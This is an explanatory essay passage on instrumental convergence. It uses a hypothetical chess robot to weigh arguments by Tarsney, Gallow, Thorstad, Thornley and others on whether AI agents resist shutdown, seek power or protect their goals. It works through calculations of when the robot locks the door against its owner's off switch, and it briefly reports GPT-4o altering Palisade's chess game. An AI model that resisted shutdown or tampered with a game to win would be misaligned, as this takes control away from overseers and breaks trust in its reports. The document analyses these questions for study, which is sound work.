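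Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the counting argument to trained systems in 2023. As Thorstad explains, they assumed that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. If nobody touches the off switch while the robot learns chess, its training puts no constraint on the value it assigns to being off. Thorstad replies that systems apply what they have learned to similar cases. A model that wouldn't steal a garden snake probably wouldn't steal an albino snake, even if it had never encountered one. This is a good reply for language models, whose training covers many situations, but it is less convincing for a robot that has learned only chess, because nothing in its training resembles the switch.

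### Robots with random goals

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the convergence claim. Tarsney measures power by the range of outcomes, and of gambles over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. The agent maximizes expected utility, but its utility function is random and not biased towards any outcome. If one situation offers this agent everything another does and something more, the agent is more likely to choose it, and almost certain to do so if its range is wider in every direction.

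Staying on usually fits this description. A robot that is off can't influence anything, while a robot that is on can sit idle, with roughly the same result, or do something else. Tarsney admits that this is somewhat idealized. The repair from the earlier example is an exception, because an idle robot doesn't get its bug fixed and so can't reach the 95% win rate.

Many choices are harder to rank. Suppose a game can end in a win, a draw, a loss or an interruption, and the robot can enter one of two tournaments. In the first, it can rule out one result of its choice, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one result of its choice to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. The table gives the robot's best expected utility under two objectives.

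| Objective | Rule out one result | Favour one result |
|---|---|---|
| A win counts 1, anything else 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| A loss counts 0, anything else 1 | 1 | 5/6 |

The robot that counts wins prefers the second tournament, and the robot that tries only to avoid losses prefers the first. Tarsney used a choice of this form to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of situations and still predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose.

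Tarsney's results are most predictive when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every expected-utility maximizer would find that attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or would lose too much by trying. Once the chess robot with 100 days left has locked the door, it already expects to win 900 of its 1,000 later games, so even absolute power over them would add at most 100 wins. A robot that wanted as many games as possible, with no limit on the number of days, would have far more to gain.

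Gallow also considers agents with random desires, but his agents can care about how an outcome comes about. A robot of this kind might dislike locking doors even when doing so leads to more chess. In a single decision, a robot with random desires is exactly as likely to prefer locking the door as leaving it alone.

Gallow found three biases in decisions with several steps: towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping one's present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. The last would favour staying on in the three-state example, since a robot that is off can't choose between chess and checkers. But Gallow argues that it isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose the robot can either retire to a safe room, where it will never make another decision, or accept a one-in-six chance of burning out and face the same choice again if it survives. A robot with random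 desires is more likely to take the risk, other things being equal, because most possible plans begin with taking it.

Gallow assumes random desires for the sake of argument, and accepts as reasonable the objection that a machine trained for a task would be more likely to want to do that task. The same objection applies to Tarsney's random agents. Omohundro's robot has a known goal, so its behaviour follows from a calculation with that goal, and how likely a random goal would be to produce the same behaviour hardly matters.

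### Would the robot keep its chess goal?

Gallow found that random agents in many simple decisions are more likely to keep their desires than to change them, which gives some support to Omohundro's claim that a machine will protect its goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that rationality doesn't require a machine to do so. Being rational about means requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it currently has. Once a robot gives up chess for checkers, it no longer has the chess goal, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has.

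The timing objection is a reasonable one to the idea that a rational agent must keep its goals. It has less force against a robot built to maximize expected wins. That robot judges a change to its goal beforehand, by its present goal, and refuses because its designers built it to choose that way, whether or not rationality requires it. The objection also doesn't apply to protecting the off switch or acquiring resources, since neither changes the robot's goal.

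### A robot with something else to lose

Thorstad's point about agents with several goals is more damaging to the general thesis. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Similarly, staying switched on might help a machine with one of its goals but conflict with others, such as respecting what people want.

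In the robot's calculation, another goal of this kind raises c. If the robot counts defying its owner as a loss of 500 wins, it doesn't lock the door, because locking it gains only 449.1. But a fixed penalty fails when the robot has enough to gain. If the robot could stay on for 200 days instead of 100, V would be 1,800 and q × V would be 900, so it would lock the door despite the penalty. Thorstad considers a similar failure on a much larger scale, which he calls *rapid swamping*, where a machine values some goal so highly that achieving enough of it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. A robot that ranked compliance above any number of wins would not have this weakness.

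Thorstad doubts that developers will deploy machines with such badly balanced goals, partly because language models understand morality well. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It said it would not, and gave sensible reasons. But an answer to a moral question is weak evidence of what a model will do when it has a task and a command line. GPT-4o was among the models that usually altered Palisade's chess game under one version of the prompt.

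Omohundro's defenders can accept that other goals may restrain a machine. Omohundro wrote that the drives will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", and giving the robot a second goal that outweighs the first is a way to counteract them. The original robot has only its chess goal, so its only reason not to block the switch is the chess it would miss while doing so. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly conclude that an agent holds back from taking resources only if its utility function gives it a strong enough reason to.

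A theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which Thorstad discusses, supports the defenders' claim about the off switch. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers its prospects with the shutdown button unpressed will reliably prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers its prospects with the button pressed will press it. One condition is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about whether it has tampered. Thorstad thinks many agents would fail this condition once a person had asked them to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat the things it finds on walks but drops them when told to.

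The chess robot meets the condition, because its objective gives no value to obeying instructions. Thorstad's other reply is that a request to shut down is information, since it suggests that something may go badly wrong if the machine carries on. The robot could use this information, but only to predict its wins. If the owner wants to switch it off because it will otherwise overheat and lose its next 500 games, the robot has a reason to comply. If the owner is worried that it will hurt somebody, the robot has no reason to comply unless hurting somebody would lead to fewer wins.
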